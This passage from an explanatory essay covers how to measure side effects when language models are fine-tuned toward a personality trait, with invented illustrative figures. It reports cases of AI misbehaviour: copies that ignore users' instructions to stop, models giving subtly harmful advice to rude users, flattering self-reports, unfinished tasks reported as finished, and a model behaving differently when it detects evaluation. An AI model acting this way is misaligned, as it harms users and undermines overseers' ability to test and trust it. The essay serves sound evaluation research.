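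*Story Imprinting* used a similar control. It kept the dialogue in its stories the same and varied only the narration, so that a character's body language suggested liking spreadsheets, disliking them or neither. The neutral group matters because Costa and Vicente found that even harmless fine-tuning can change a model.

The developer then measures all five traits and their facets in several ways:

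- The copies fill in questionnaires in many wordings, including some like those in *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales*, which make the flattering answer harder to spot.
- They complete 1,000 open-ended tasks. Judges rate the replies without knowing which copy wrote them. People rate a sample, and models from other developers rate the rest.
- The developer checks the work itself, for instance by counting skipped steps and unfinished tasks reported as finished.

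A model's activations can also be used to measure its traits. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that prompts a model to show high and low levels of a trait, finds the direction between the two sets of activations, and estimates the trait from where other activations fall along it. Nothing comparable exists for people, but this measure supplements tests of behaviour rather than replacing them.

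The developer repeats the open-ended tasks after long conversations, some about code and some emotional, and again after giving both groups the same further training in mathematics. The results in this table are invented. They show the difference between the conscientious and neutral copies, in standard deviations of the neutral copies' scores.

| Trait (invented numbers) | Questionnaire | Judges, new conversation | Judges, after long conversations | Judges, after further training |
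|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness (target) | +0.90 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| Agreeableness | +0.40 | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 | +0.08 | +0.10 | +0.08 |
| Extraversion | +0.20 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Openness | +0.08 | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Spillover ratio | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The spillover ratio, the average size of the side effects divided by the change in the target, works out as follows for the judges' first ratings:

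(0.06 + 0.08 + 0.04 + 0.06) ÷ 4 ÷ 0.60 = 0.10

The questionnaire gives a ratio three times as high, and every change it shows is flattering. The judges saw a smaller gain in conscientiousness and none of the other improvements, so most of the apparent spillover probably came from a more flattering self-description.

After further training, the judges' ratio also reaches 0.30, but the side effects still average 0.06. The ratio tripled because conscientiousness fell from 0.60 to 0.20, so the developer should report the side effects themselves alongside the ratio.

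Side effects this small could also be chance. Suppose copies with the same training typically differ from one another by 0.10. With four copies in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 0.10 × √(1/4 + 1/4), or 0.07. Chance alone would produce side effects averaging about 0.06 in size, which is what the judges found. Rating more replies from the same eight copies would not solve this, because the uncertainty comes from the training. Using sixteen copies in each group would halve the standard error.

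The intended change might also have been uneven across the facets. If organisation rose by 0.90, productiveness by 0.80 and responsibility by only 0.10, the average would still be 0.60. A developer who mainly wanted honest reports of unfinished work would have got very little of what they wanted.

### A harmful side effect behind a small average

Suppose that in 50 of the 1,000 tasks the user tells the assistant to stop partway through. On average, the neutral copies keep going in 1 of the 50, and the conscientious copies in 15. The training has taught the conscientious copies to finish what they start, even when the user tells them to stop.

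This hardly affects the scores in the table. The judges rate agreeableness from 1 to 5. They usually give a 4, but they give a 1 to a reply that ignores the user. Fourteen extra such replies lower the average by 14 × 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.042 points. The standard deviation is 0.70, so the average falls by 0.06 standard deviations. That accounts for the entire change in agreeableness in the table and is too small to distinguish from chance. But the assistant now ignores 30 per cent of instructions to stop, up from 2 per cent.

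To catch this, the developer has to decide before training which behaviours would be unacceptable, test enough situations that might provoke them, and report the results for each behaviour separately. These checks are necessary even when the spillover ratio is low.

*Story Imprinting* found a side effect that most tests would miss. It fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, of which 100 showed a helpful character who began giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. It then tested each trained copy in 720 conversations with a polite simulated user and 720 with a rude one. The assistant gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of the conversations with rude users and in none with polite users. If one user in 50 were rude, the overall rate would be about 0.3 per cent, and a developer who tested only with polite users would have found no harmful advice.

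### What is easier with models, and what is harder

The greatest advantage of working with models is that every group can start from identical copies, whereas human trials rely on random assignment to make groups similar on average. Researchers can also replay the same conversation with every copy. A developer could run the full experiment that psychologists lack, with one group for each of the Big Five traits and a neutral group. At four copies per group, that would take 24 training runs.

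Questionnaires are harder to use because models' scores depend on the wording and the order of the answers, a problem that *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) also reviews. Steadier scores would not be enough, since Han and colleagues found that scores were steadier after instruction training but still predicted behaviour poorly.

Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents stating that it adds certain notes to its code only during evaluations. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. A participant in a human trial may also try to please the researchers, but the PEACH researchers could at least ask friends who saw the person outside the study. The closest equivalent for a model is a sample of its ordinary work,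 which developers can collect only with due regard for users' privacy.

Neutral training text is hard to write because any reply suggests something about whoever would give it, so it also helps to test the model before fine-tuning. *Story Imprinting* repeated its experiment with another model, Kimi-K2.6, which sometimes gave harmful advice to rude users without any sabotage stories, and even without fine-tuning. In some of the conversations, the model withdrew safe advice after an insult, apparently because it treated the insult as a rejection of the advice. Without these comparisons, the stories would have appeared to cause a habit the model already had.

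Extra copies also don't make the result more general. Testing sixteen copies of one model reliably shows what the training does to that model, much as repeating a course on one person, if that were possible, would show what it does to her. To learn what the training does to models in general, researchers have to repeat the trial on models with different origins. These are scarcer than they seem, because many of the about 4,500 models that Sühr and colleagues count on one public leaderboard are versions of the same few.
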